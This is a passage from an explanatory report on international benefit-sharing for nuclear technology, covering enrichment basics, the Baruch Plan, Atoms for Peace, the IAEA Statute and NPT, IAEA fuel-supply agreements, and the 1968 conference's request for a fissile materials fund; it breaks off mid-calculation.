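# International benefit-sharing arrangements for access to dangerous technologies

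## Nuclear material, peaceful use and the bargain between states

Benefit-sharing arrangements give states that accept controls on a dangerous technology a share in the benefits of its civil use, in the form of material, services, training, access or money. The longest-running ones concern nuclear energy. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear plants to inspectors. In return, states with advanced nuclear industries promise to help with reactors, fuel and knowledge. The agreements on chemical and biological weapons contain related promises. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the first American plan for controlling atomic energy for lessons about artificial intelligence.

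### Why reactors and bombs share their material

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons that split other nuclei. Most power reactors need fuel with a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and bombs need a much higher share. Raising that share is called enrichment. The standard method uses centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, and the gas near the axis, which is richer in uranium-235, passes to the next centrifuge. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

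Nearly all commercial fuel contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Uranium below 20% counts as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium above 20% as highly enriched (HEU); weapon designers prefer about 93%. The 20% line is partly a convention. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that material above 10% could in theory make a practical weapon, while the physicist John Holdren puts the theoretical limit at about 20% and thinks a bomb at that level is hardly practical. Both figures are above the enrichment level of ordinary reactor fuel.

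It is nevertheless much closer to weapon material than the percentages suggest. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), works through the arithmetic. The feed a plant needs for each kilogram of product is

F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

where xp, xf and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the leftover "tails". With natural uranium as feed and 0.3% left in the tails, a kilogram of 5% fuel takes 11.75 kg of uranium, and a kilogram at 93% takes 232 kg. Engineers measure the effort of sorting the isotopes in separative work units: about 7.3 for the kilogram of fuel and 202 for the kilogram of weapon material. A plant that starts from 5% fuel, however, needs only 58 further units to make that same kilogram, because 71% of the work went into the fuel.

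The same centrifuges can also enrich uranium for either reactors or bombs. About 2,900 modern ones can keep one large power reactor in fuel, and on Holdren's figures they could instead enrich enough uranium each year for some 15 bombs of the simplest design, or about twice as many of a more efficient one. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran could perform an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 units of separative work a year. That was too little for its single power reactor, which needs around 150,000 and runs on Russian fuel, but even the lower figure would in theory have been enough for about six simple bombs a year.

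A state that holds low-enriched uranium (LEU) but has no enrichment plant cannot enrich it to weapons grade. Supplying fuel is therefore much safer than supplying the means to make it, at least until the fuel has been used in a reactor. In the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing. It can then be used in new fuel or in a weapon. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with little plutonium-240, but SIPRI judges most mixtures weapon-usable. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a first bomb, and advanced programmes can make one with 3.5 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). The same paper cites India as a state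 that used a civil reactor programme as cover and a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium for its weapons.

Stocks of separated plutonium are large even outside nuclear arsenals. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that the world held about 570 tonnes at the start of 2025, including about 430 tonnes that was not available for weapons. States without nuclear weapons owned about 47 tonnes, enough for more than 5,000 bombs at 8 kg each. Nearly all of it belonged to Japan, and all of it was under safeguards, the accounting, reporting and inspection that check that material stays in peaceful use.

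For these reasons specialists treat enrichment and reprocessing as the sensitive steps. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned that their spread might prove the "Achilles' heel" of efforts to stop nuclear proliferation. But the expert group he appointed found, in the IAEA report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), that most states that wanted nuclear weapons had built dedicated weapons programmes and only a few had drawn on civil plants. The group still thought it undesirable for every state with a nuclear programme to have its own enrichment and reprocessing.

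### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

Governments linked access to control within months of Hiroshima. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to exchange basic scientific literature with any nation that would do the same, once there were enforceable safeguards against its use for destruction. The following March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection would never be adequate while national governments ran nuclear plants, and proposed that an international authority own or operate the dangerous ones.

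Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 and added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterward. Neither side compromised, and by early 1947 the Baruch Plan had effectively failed, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

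Meanwhile the United States tried to keep nuclear technology and uranium from other states. A 1946 Act of Congress barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. The United States, Britain and Canada also set out to corner the uranium supply. One American delegate hoped that states outside the group would have to pay a "price of admission" for ore by renouncing nuclear weapons. This was a benefit-sharing scheme of a sort, but it was coercive and depended on there being no other seller. For several years the three countries bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. France tried to buy uranium from Canada, but the talks broke down because Canada insisted on safeguards. In 1963 South Africa agreed to sell to France without safeguards, at a third of the price Canada had quoted. This account comes from *History of the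 International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) by David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's Statute and then worked there for more than two decades.

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested nuclear weapons, so the United States no longer had a monopoly. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly on 8 December that year, President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) proposed a different scheme, in which governments with nuclear material would make "joint contributions from their stockpiles" to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would store and guard this "bank of fissionable material" and find ways to allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world".

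He wanted the bank to spread the civil benefits of nuclear energy and gradually draw material out of the arsenals. He also saw a practical advantage over Baruch's approach, since states could begin with small contributions before agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection. The speech contained a good deal about protecting the bank from seizure and almost nothing about checking what recipients did with their share.

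The disarmament half failed. Fischer calls it a "technical fix" that could not work until the two powers had decided to shrink their arsenals, and during Eisenhower's presidency the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700. The sharing half also had critics, including a British writer of the 1960s who was baffled that states with nuclear weapons would spread the industry needed to make them. Fischer replies that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that the choice was between a leaking embargo and sharing under controls. He is defending his old employer, but the Soviet and British tests support his view that withholding the technology worked poorly, though they don't settle whether sharing made matters worse.

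Negotiators turned Eisenhower's speech into a charter, the IAEA Statute, which 81 states approved unanimously in October 1956. Article II directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose. The second task added a check on recipients that the speech had lacked. The Statute also provides for members to offer material through the agency. It regulates special fissionable material most closely, which means plutonium-239, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233.

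The Statute tied safeguards to assistance, so they covered only what the agency supplied or arranged and anything else states asked it to cover. A state that obtained its reactor elsewhere and made no such request did not have to accept agency inspections. This gap mattered from the start because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Fischer recalled in the IAEA's *Bulletin* that in 1957 and for several years afterwards the agency had "nothing to safeguard". Nuclear material moved under American bilateral safeguards, under those of the European Atomic Energy Community, or without any safeguards.

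### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, safeguards on single plants and fuel shipments looked inadequate, and the United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. This led to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970 (IAEA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1970).

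The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose full text is available from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built a nuclear device.

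Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake in turn not to receive, make or acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever the material came from. This duty is much wider than the one in the Statute, but the treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. The article's second paragraph bars all parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce special fissionable material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The buyer need not have joined the treaty, so states outside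 it could also take part in nuclear trade. The third paragraph, which refers expressly to Article IV, requires that safeguards avoid hampering economic development or international cooperation.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out the benefit. Its first paragraph protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. The second commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Parties able to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states party to the treaty and with regard for the needs of developing areas. Article V adds a promise about peaceful nuclear explosions. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards an early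 end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

Some of these promises bind much more firmly than others. Inspectors can check a state's material against its declarations under Article III, but nobody can measure the "fullest possible" exchange, because the treaty fixes no quantity, price or timetable and a supplier can always argue that a particular sale was not possible. Article VI also sets no deadline for disarmament. Many non-nuclear-weapon states have told successive conferences that disarmament is too slow, and the 2005 expert group reported that they cite this as a reason to resist new restrictions on themselves. Recent events will not have reassured them. IPFM reports that Russia formally left its plutonium disposal agreement with the United States in October 2025, and that France has stated it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material released when it reduced its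 arsenal in the 1990s.

The hardest dispute is over the sensitive steps, enrichment and reprocessing, which Article IV does not mention. States that want their own plants read the right to "production" of nuclear energy as covering these steps, and many regard any attempt to deny the technology to newcomers as contrary to the letter and spirit of the article. Those who favour denial point to what the expert group called "breakout", in which a state lawfully builds an enrichment plant under safeguards, gives the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X requires, and then uses the plant for weapons. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal after the IAEA had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, came closest to this, although it had acquired most of its nuclear material and infrastructure before joining the treaty. The wording of Article IV supports the case for access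 better than the case for denial, but it does not address breakout.

### Five questions for any arrangement

Any scheme that offers benefits in return for control must specify what states share, who holds it, who qualifies, what checks apply, and what happens after a breach or a refusal. The two founding nuclear texts differ on these points.

| Question | IAEA Statute (1956) | NPT (1968) |
|---|---|---|
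| What do states share? | Material, equipment, services, information and training | Equipment, material and information |
| Who holds it? | The supplying member or the agency | No common holder |
| Who qualifies? | Members whose peaceful projects the agency's board approves | All parties, with special regard for non-nuclear-weapon states and developing areas |
| What checks apply? | Safeguards on the assisted project | Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states |
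| What happens after a breach? | The board reports it to the Security Council and may suspend help and call for the return of material | No penalty in the text |
| What happens after a refusal to supply? | No remedy in the supply provisions; members offer what they "deem advisable" | No specific remedy in the text |

The last row has caused trouble because a state that gives up enrichment depends on those that keep it. Russia alone provides about 44% of the world's enrichment services, according to the Department of Energy. The 2005 expert group thought the commercial market met demand well, but it also saw a risk that a supplier might cut off a customer to gain leverage, for reasons unrelated to weapons. That customer would have little to rely on in either text beyond a general duty to cooperate.

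## How the IAEA passed nuclear material from suppliers to users

Eisenhower's proposed bank would have stored nuclear material itself. The IAEA Statute allows the agency to keep material in its own depots, but requires it to guard the material against theft and seizure and to spread its stores so that no country or region holds a large concentration. By 1969, twelve years after the agency opened, no supplier had given it a stock to hold. Its Board of Governors, then a 25-member executive body, explained in the IAEA's *Fund of Special Fissionable Materials* (1969) that the agency had acted in every international transfer as an unpaid intermediary between two members. The Board wrote this memorandum because a conference of states without nuclear weapons had asked for a fund of such material.

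### What the suppliers pledged

Under Article IX of the Statute, members may offer special fissionable material in whatever quantity they choose. They tell the agency how much they are offering and in what form, and they may store it themselves until it is needed. When the agency asks, the member must deliver the material "without delay" to whichever other member the agency names. The supplying member cannot reserve the material for a particular project, and it needs the Board's approval to change the amount offered.

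The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom offered the IAEA uranium-235 in 1957. They settled the terms in agreements signed on 11 May 1959, which appear in the agency's *The Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials* (1959). Each country kept the uranium on its own territory until the agency called for it.

| | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
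| Uranium-235 pledged | 5,070 kg | 50 kg | 20 kg |
| Price | The US Atomic Energy Commission's published domestic charges | Based on the lowest international prices at the time of delivery | At least as good as the best offer to any other foreign customer |
| Enrichment limit | 20%, or higher by agreement for research | 20% | 20%, or higher by agreement for research |
| Duration | 20 years | Until one year after either side ended it | Until the end of any year after 1960 in which Britain gave notice |

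The United States promised 5,000 kg, and also promised to match whatever all other members offered before 1 July 1960. They offered 70 kg between them, so the matching promise added only another 70 kg. The United States accounted for nearly 99% of the total of 5,140 kg. It later added 3 kg of plutonium and half a kilogram of uranium-233.

These quantities are for the uranium-235 alone. The fuel containing it would have weighed about 26 tonnes at 20% enrichment, or 171 tonnes at 3%.

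The 20% limit suited power reactors, but many research reactors of the time used much more highly enriched fuel, which is why the American and British agreements included an exception. US law also allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to give the agency up to $50,000 worth of material a year for research or medical use, and the Commission had done so every year since 1960, for a total of $500,000. None of this material was available for power reactors, and the recipient government had to pay to have it made into fuel and shipped.

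### From request to delivery

To get uranium from the pledged stock, a state first had to propose a project under Article XI and explain its purpose and extent. The agency could send experts to examine the project. The Board then considered whether the project was useful and feasible, whether the state had adequate plans, money and staff, and whether its safety standards were good enough. The Board also had to consider whether the state could get what it needed by itself, how to distribute the available material equitably, and "the special needs of the under-developed areas of the world".

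The IAEA Statute assigns no weights to these considerations. The Board had to take poor countries' claims into account, but those countries had no quota or automatic priority. The criteria could also conflict. A government short of money and trained staff had a good case for help, but the same shortages might make it hard to show that it could carry out the project.

The agency then looked for a supplier. It took into account any preference the requesting government had; if there was none, it asked the members likely to have the material. Most large requests were for fuel for a particular reactor, so the reactor's design determined the type of fuel element. The country that supplied the uranium usually also made it into fuel, though another country could do so.

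Two agreements were then necessary. In the project agreement, the recipient promised the agency not to use the help for any military purpose and accepted safeguards under Article XII, although the small quantities sent for research projects usually fell below the threshold for safeguards. The project agreement also covered the allocation of the material, safe shipment, charges, inventions and disputes. The supply agreement fixed the exact type and quantity of material, the price and other terms of sale. The supplier and the agency had to sign it, and the recipient joined for convenience.

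The supplier then delivered the material to the recipient. Article IX makes the agency responsible for specifying the place and method of delivery, verifying the quantity and reporting it to the members. Article XIII requires the agency to reimburse suppliers unless the Board and the supplier agree otherwise, and the Statute also lets the agency charge for storage and handling. In practice the recipient normally got the supplier's own price and terms, and the agency added no charge for its work.

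An early sale of natural uranium worked differently. The IAEA's *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* reproduces the March 1959 agreements under which the agency supplied about three tonnes of the metal to Japan. Canada gave the uranium to the agency, which then sold it to Japan. The agency could therefore act as a seller when a member was willing to donate material. The sale was separate from the 1959 pledges because the Statute classes natural uranium as "source material" rather than special fissionable material.

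### What had moved by June 1969

By June 1969 the agency had arranged about 65 transfers of special fissionable material from four suppliers (France was the fourth) to 15 states. According to the IAEA Board, they totalled about 54.5 kg of uranium-235 and 811 g of plutonium. About half of the transfers were gifts. All the material went to research reactors or other research, except 1.7 kg of uranium-235 for a power reactor in Pakistan that ran mainly on natural uranium.

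Measured against the pledges, the use of uranium-235 was

54.5 kg / 5,140 kg ≈ 1.1%

The IAEA's itemised list, *Materials Delivered by Member States* (1969), shows that the 54.5 kg figure excludes uranium that was later returned. Norway leased about 100 kg from the United States in two batches, in 1961 and 1964, and had sent back nearly 98 kg by April 1968. Including the returned uranium brings the total to about 152 kg, still only 3% of the pledges. The list also includes small gifts of plutonium to Turkey and India, which are not among the Board's 15 recipients, and small deliveries to the agency itself, some of less than a milligram.

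Some transfers involved no shipment at the time. Belgium had bought American uranium in 1958, and in 1962 it donated the material to the Congo through the agency. Argentina took ownership of American uranium it was already leasing. Both are counted among the 65 transfers, so the total somewhat overstates how often the agency supplied material.

The quantities were small, but some of the material was enriched to about the level weapon designers prefer. In September 1967 Iran received 5.2 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 93%, partly as a gift and partly as a sale. Spain received 10.1 kg at 90% the following February. Both shipments came from the United States under the research exception. The channel had been set up mainly to supply low-enriched uranium, but it also delivered highly enriched uranium to research reactors.

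### How long the stock would have lasted

More than 5,000 kg of uranium-235 remained unused. The Board stated that the available quantity could fuel one large light-water reactor (the common type, cooled by ordinary water) for no more than 10 to 15 years, about half its lifetime, even if all the plutonium the reactor produced were recycled.

Holdren's figures for Iran's power reactor (150,000 separative work units a year) and for 5% fuel (7.3 units per kilogram) allow a rough check:

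- fuel needed each year: 150,000 / 7.3 ≈ 20,500 kg
- uranium-235 in that fuel: 20,500 × 0.05 ≈ 1,030 kg
- life of the whole pledge: 5,140 / 1,030 ≈ 5 years

Without recycling, the pledge would have lasted such a reactor about five years. To stretch it to ten, plutonium and uranium recovered from the spent fuel would have had to replace half of the fresh uranium-235, and to stretch it to fifteen, two-thirds. But the Board did not say how large a reactor it had in mind, and a reactor half that size would have run for ten years without recycling. Since the Board was giving an upper limit, the calculation is consistent with its statement, though fifteen years looks optimistic for a reactor as large as Iran's because it would depend so heavily on recycling.

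The stock was also small compared with what the agency expected developing countries to need. The IAEA's *Report to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (1969) forecast 16,000 to 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in Africa, Latin America and Asia (excluding Japan and mainland China) by 1980, equivalent to 16 to 20 large reactors. If all of them had used enriched uranium at the rate above, they would have consumed the entire pledge in three or four months.

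### Why most states bought directly

The agency charged the same price as a supplier selling directly, so price does not explain why the stock went unused, but its other terms were worse. Since 1959, the three suppliers, and the United States in particular, had improved the terms of their bilateral deals but not those of their agreements with the agency. The IAEA Board identified four main differences.

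One drawback of buying through the agency was the length of the contract. The agency had only arranged enough enriched uranium to load one reactor core at a time, and most of the process had to be repeated for the next load. One supplier would guarantee a power station's fuel for its whole lifetime, up to 30 years, if the customer bought directly. The agency's procedure was a nuisance for a research reactor, but a delay could be very expensive for a power station. As an example of the paperwork, *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance to Yugoslavia* (IAEA, 1975) contains amendments to the third supply agreement for a single research reactor project.

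Bilateral customers could also stockpile fuel, which could keep their power stations running if deliveries stopped. One supplier accepted orders for advance delivery of a customer's estimated needs for five years, and would consider longer periods. The Board saw no reason why the agency could not arrange this too, but the agency had not yet done so.

The agency could not yet arrange toll enrichment, in which a customer supplies its own natural uranium and pays only to have it enriched. This suits a state that has uranium mines or can buy ore cheaply.

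A customer buying under a bilateral agreement could have its fuel fabricated or reprocessed in a third country, and one supplier would agree to this whenever a customer asked. The IAEA found it difficult to arrange these services outside the supplier's own country, although it had done so in a few cases. The difference mattered to buyers whose reactor and uranium came from different countries.

The agency did have two advantages. It could offer the free American material, and it could help some states get material they could not otherwise have obtained. Gifts made up a large share of the transfers, which suggests that the free material was a major attraction.

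Better terms probably would not have led to much more use in the 1960s. The IAEA's *Annual Report of the Board of Governors to the General Conference* (1969) pointed out that the nuclear power stations that seemed economical were large compared with the electricity needs of many developing countries, and that their capital costs were high and rising. Few such countries were ready to buy one, whatever the terms of the fuel contract.

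Research reactors could not have used up the stock either. Large bilateral programmes had helped to introduce 41 of them in developing countries, so there was demand, but much of it bypassed the agency. Even if each had needed as much uranium-235 as Iran received in 1967, all 41 would have taken about 210 kg, or 4% of the pledges. Refuelling would have added to this, but only power reactors could have used much of the stock.

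Developing countries had only five power reactor projects, and foreign governments had financed them on favourable terms. India paid for its two Tarapur plants with an American loan at 3 to 4% interest, repayable over 40 years. Canada covered the foreign-currency costs of Pakistan's plant with a grant and a loan. A government that had already negotiated a reactor and a loan with another government had little reason to order its fuel through the IAEA, particularly if the agency could promise only one core load. The IAEA doubted that such favourable terms would continue after the first few plants.

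Meanwhile, states were asking the agency for other kinds of help. Requests under its regular technical assistance programme, mainly for experts and equipment, rose from $1.5 million in 1962 to $3.7 million in 1969, while the share the agency could meet fell from about half to about a quarter. The suppliers had pledged uranium, but these states mostly lacked money and expertise.

Low demand is therefore the better explanation for the 1% figure. Poor terms help to explain why the agency met so little of the demand that did exist, and they would have mattered much more once developing countries began ordering many power stations. The Board understandably concentrated on terms, because suppliers could change them fairly easily, while nobody could quickly make reactors smaller or cheaper. In 1969 the agency asked the three suppliers whether they would offer it the same terms as in their bilateral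 agreements, and more uranium.

### What supply through the IAEA amounts to now

The American agreement is still in force, but its terms have changed. A 1974 amendment, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials* (1974), removed the promise to sell at domestic US prices and the arrangement for returning material to the United States for reprocessing. It also extended the agreement from 20 years to 55.

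A further amendment made the conditions much stricter (IAEA, *The Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials*, 1980). A non-nuclear-weapon state could now receive American supplies through the agency only if it had safeguards on all its nuclear activities. It also needed American consent to reprocess the material, enrich it further or pass it on to another state. The United States gained the right to demand the material back if the recipient exploded a nuclear device or seriously breached its safeguards agreement. The supplier thus kept considerable control over the material after delivery, although the agency remained the intermediary.

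The latest extension, in the IAEA's *The Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials* (2014), lengthened the agreement's term to 95 years, so it will run until 2054. The agreement's main uses have changed little. Intelligence Community News' *Obama wants to extend U.S* describes them as American exports to IAEA members for research reactors and, in some cases, power reactors.

According to *IAEA Activities on Safety of Research Reactors* (Sears, Shokr and colleagues, 2017), 27 research reactors in 23 countries were under project and supply agreements in December 2017. About 218 research reactors were operating worldwide at the time. *Research Reactor Safety* (Christensen, 2025) lists security of fuel supply for certain reactor types among the current problems.

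After delivery, the IAEA monitors whether reactors under these agreements operate in line with its safety standards, and it provides reviews and training, according to its *Operational safety of research reactors*. It has also brought the reactors' operators together about every two years since 2005. The IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Safety of Research Reactors* (2025) set the agenda for a meeting in Vienna that October, where operators were to review their safety indicators for 2023 and 2024. These countries thus get continuing technical help along with the fuel, in exchange for regular reporting.

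A separate scheme now covers power reactor fuel. Kazinform's *IAEA approves deal with Kazakhstan to create low enriched uranium reserve* reports that the agency's Board approved a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of LEU in Kazakhstan for members that cannot obtain fuel in any other way.

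## The 1968 request for a fund of special fissionable materials

The request that led to the IAEA Board's memorandum came from the Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States, which met in Geneva from 29 August to 28 September 1968. As many as 84 delegations voted there. The NPT had opened for signature two months earlier. Much of the debate was about what states should get in return for giving up nuclear weapons, whether protection from nuclear attack, disarmament by the nuclear powers or help with nuclear energy.

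The timing of the conference was partly accidental. The UN General Assembly had called for it in late 1966, when the treaty was still under negotiation. Pakistan's foreign minister claimed wide support for the idea. His predecessor, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, replied in *Pakistan and Nuclear-Proliferation* (1966) that 56 states had abstained, including every major nuclear power except Britain, and that an abstention in such cases was a polite vote against. A preparatory committee worked on the agenda through much of 1967, according to the list of conference papers in UNODA's *UN Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States (1968)*. The separate committee drafting the NPT adjourned that December without finishing it, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1967. By the time the delegates reached Geneva, the treaty's text was final, so they could no longer change it, though they could still decline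 to sign.

Sixty-two states had signed the treaty on the first day, but India and Brazil opposed it, and Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Many other governments were waiting for the outcome of the conference, according to ACDA (2025), a once-confidential history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, nine days before the conference opened, had also led Italy to reverse a decision to sign.

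The United States and the Soviet Union worried that the conference would impede the treaty or become a permanent organisation. Their delegates made no public speeches and submitted no papers, but worked privately through friendly governments. Resolutions needed a two-thirds majority, which helped them. One Latin American proposal, for a further conference on security guarantees, failed by a single vote because the delegate of Dahomey (now Benin), who had supported it in committee, did not arrive in time. The American history may exaggerate Washington's influence, but it openly records the resolutions that Washington could not stop, including the one on the fund.

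### What the conference asked for

The conference adopted 14 resolutions. In three of them, it asked the IAEA to look into ways to improve access to nuclear material or to funding for nuclear projects.

| | Resolution H | Resolution I | Resolution J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the IAEA | Study how to ensure access to special fissionable material "on a commercial basis" | Examine how to finance a Special Nuclear Fund of grants and cheap loans | Consider setting up a fund of special fissionable material |
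| Intended recipients | States accepting NPT safeguards | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the IAEA, particularly in developing areas | Non-nuclear-weapon states, particularly developing countries |
| Sponsors | Seven states, including Switzerland, Japan and Scandinavian countries | Pakistan | Brazil |
| Votes for, against and abstaining | 51, 15, 16 | 70, 0, 4 | 57, 0, 22 |

Resolution H began as a much stronger text. On 12 September, Switzerland proposed that the nuclear powers give precise undertakings on access to technology and fissionable material, without discriminating between buyers. Such undertakings would have been easier to enforce than Article IV's promise of the "fullest possible" exchange. The United States told its delegation to argue that the treaty already did as much as was realistic, that it had itself concluded more than 30 agreements on peaceful uses, and that enriched uranium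 was plentiful. It also passed a milder draft to the Scandinavian countries and encouraged Japan to submit a moderate one.

The merged text recommended a study and called on the nuclear powers to facilitate supplies only to states that accepted safeguards under Article III of the NPT. Some delegations tried and failed to strengthen the demands on the nuclear powers and loosen the wording on safeguards. The resolution was the only one of the three to receive votes against it.

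Pakistan's resolution concerned the Special Nuclear Fund, which would provide grants and long-term, low-interest loans for nuclear projects that the IAEA had found technically feasible and economically viable. The resolution only recommended that the agency examine how to raise the money. It committed nobody to contribute, which may be why it passed so easily.

Brazil's resolution went furthest. It called for the nuclear powers to supply the fund with material "in adequate quantities and at reasonable prices", and to take "primary responsibility" for financing two programmes, one for nuclear research within the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and one at the World Bank for nuclear projects. According to ACDA, the United States rejected the idea that being a nuclear power made it primarily responsible for the costs. It also could not see how the fund would differ from existing arrangements.

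Italy went further in a working paper, proposing to transfer fissionable material from military stocks to peaceful use in non-nuclear countries, which would have revived the disarmament half of Eisenhower's plan. The United States opposed this too. The request that reached the IAEA did not mention military stocks.

### What the request left open

The United States reasonably asked what a new fund would add. Suppliers had already pledged the IAEA more than 5,000 kg of uranium-235 at their ordinary prices. A new fund could have improved on this by being larger, charging developing countries less, giving the agency physical custody of the material, or guaranteeing deliveries over a reactor's whole life. Each option would have required something different from the suppliers, and the conference did not choose between them.

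The phrase "adequate quantities" is vague on its own. A few hundred kilograms of uranium-235 would have met much of the need for research reactors, but one large power reactor, without recycled fuel, would need about 31 tonnes over 30 years, six times the total the suppliers had pledged.

It was also unclear who would qualify. The conference asked for a fund for non-nuclear-weapon states, without limiting it to those that joined the NPT. Brazil itself still opposed the treaty and, according to the IAEA's list of the votes, had abstained in June when the General Assembly commended it. Any state that drew on the fund would have had to accept IAEA safeguards on the assisted project, but these were much narrower than the safeguards in the NPT. A state that could get the material on these easier conditions would have had less reason to join the treaty.

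### From New York to Vienna and back

On 20 December 1968, the General Assembly endorsed the conference's declaration in resolution 2456 A but only took note of the individual resolutions. It invited the IAEA, the World Bank and UNDP to continue studying Resolution J, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the Results of the Conference* (1969). The vote was 103 to 7, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *1750th Plenary Meeting*, 1968).

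The Soviet Union and its allies cast all seven votes against, for reasons other than the fund. The Soviet delegate complained that opponents of the NPT were using the conference to delay the treaty, rejected the division of states into nuclear and non-nuclear, and protested at the exclusion of East Germany. He supported sending the conference's "constructive decisions" to the IAEA. The United States, which had opposed Resolution J in Geneva, voted for resolution 2456 A along with Britain and France. The invitation to study the fund did not oblige them to contribute to it.

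The Assembly also commissioned an expert report, requested by Latin American states in Geneva, on what nuclear technology could do for developing countries. The United States had thought the IAEA should produce it, but the agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, had made that harder to argue by publicly criticising the ignorance of some of the conference's participants. The agency still had a large part in the report. According to the IAEA, it hosted the experts' first meeting, gave them detailed papers on each branch of nuclear technology and lent the UN a senior official to help with the drafting.

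The IAEA's Board began to consider the conference's requests in February 1969 and approved its reply in June. The reply described the uranium and plutonium that members had already pledged as "the nucleus of a fund". This was reasonable, but it changed the question from whether to establish a fund, which the conference had asked the agency to consider, to whether an existing fund needed more material.

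In May Eklund had asked the suppliers whether they would make more material available, and whether they would sell through the agency on the same terms they offered in direct sales. France, which had not joined the 1959 pledges, answered first, on 26 June. It considered the fund "amply stocked", given how slowly members were using it, and expected it to meet foreseeable needs for a long time. It promised to consider closely any request the fund could not meet.

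The United States replied on 12 August. It called its commitment "more than adequate" for the requests so far, all of which had been for research. It acknowledged that its agreement with the IAEA did not include the newer terms of its bilateral deals, such as 30-year contracts and toll enrichment. In its view these mattered mainly for power reactors, and it knew of no request to fuel one through the agency. It would consider such requests on the terms it offered bilaterally, but it preferred to wait for a specific project before settling them, because countries' needs varied and it had to allocate its enrichment capacity realistically. The IAEA circulated the French and American letters on 24 September.

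The Soviet Union and the United Kingdom wrote a day later, and the IAEA circulated their letters on 26 September. The Soviet Union also saw no need for a larger fund, since the existing one had met every request and remained largely unused. But it offered to enrich uranium for other states. A Soviet delegate had first announced this a year earlier, while the Geneva conference was still meeting. According to the record of the IAEA's *One Hundred and Twenty-First Plenary Meeting* (1969), he offered "interested non-nuclear countries" enrichment to between 2.5 and 5%, for peaceful use only. The 1969 Soviet letter set out the conditions and limited the service to non-nuclear states that had joined the NPT.

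The customer would deliver natural uranium and pay world prices for the work. It would receive uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, at up to 5% uranium-235, and could take back the leftover tails free of charge. The tails could contain between 0.20 and 0.35% uranium-235, which made a considerable difference to how much uranium the customer had to bring. With natural uranium at 0.7%, and ignoring losses, the feed for each kilogram of 5% product would be

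- with 0.20% left in the tails: (5 − 0.20) / (0.7 − 0.20) = 9.6 kg
- with 0.35% left in the tails: (5 − 0.35) / (0.7 − 0.35) ≈ 13.3 kg

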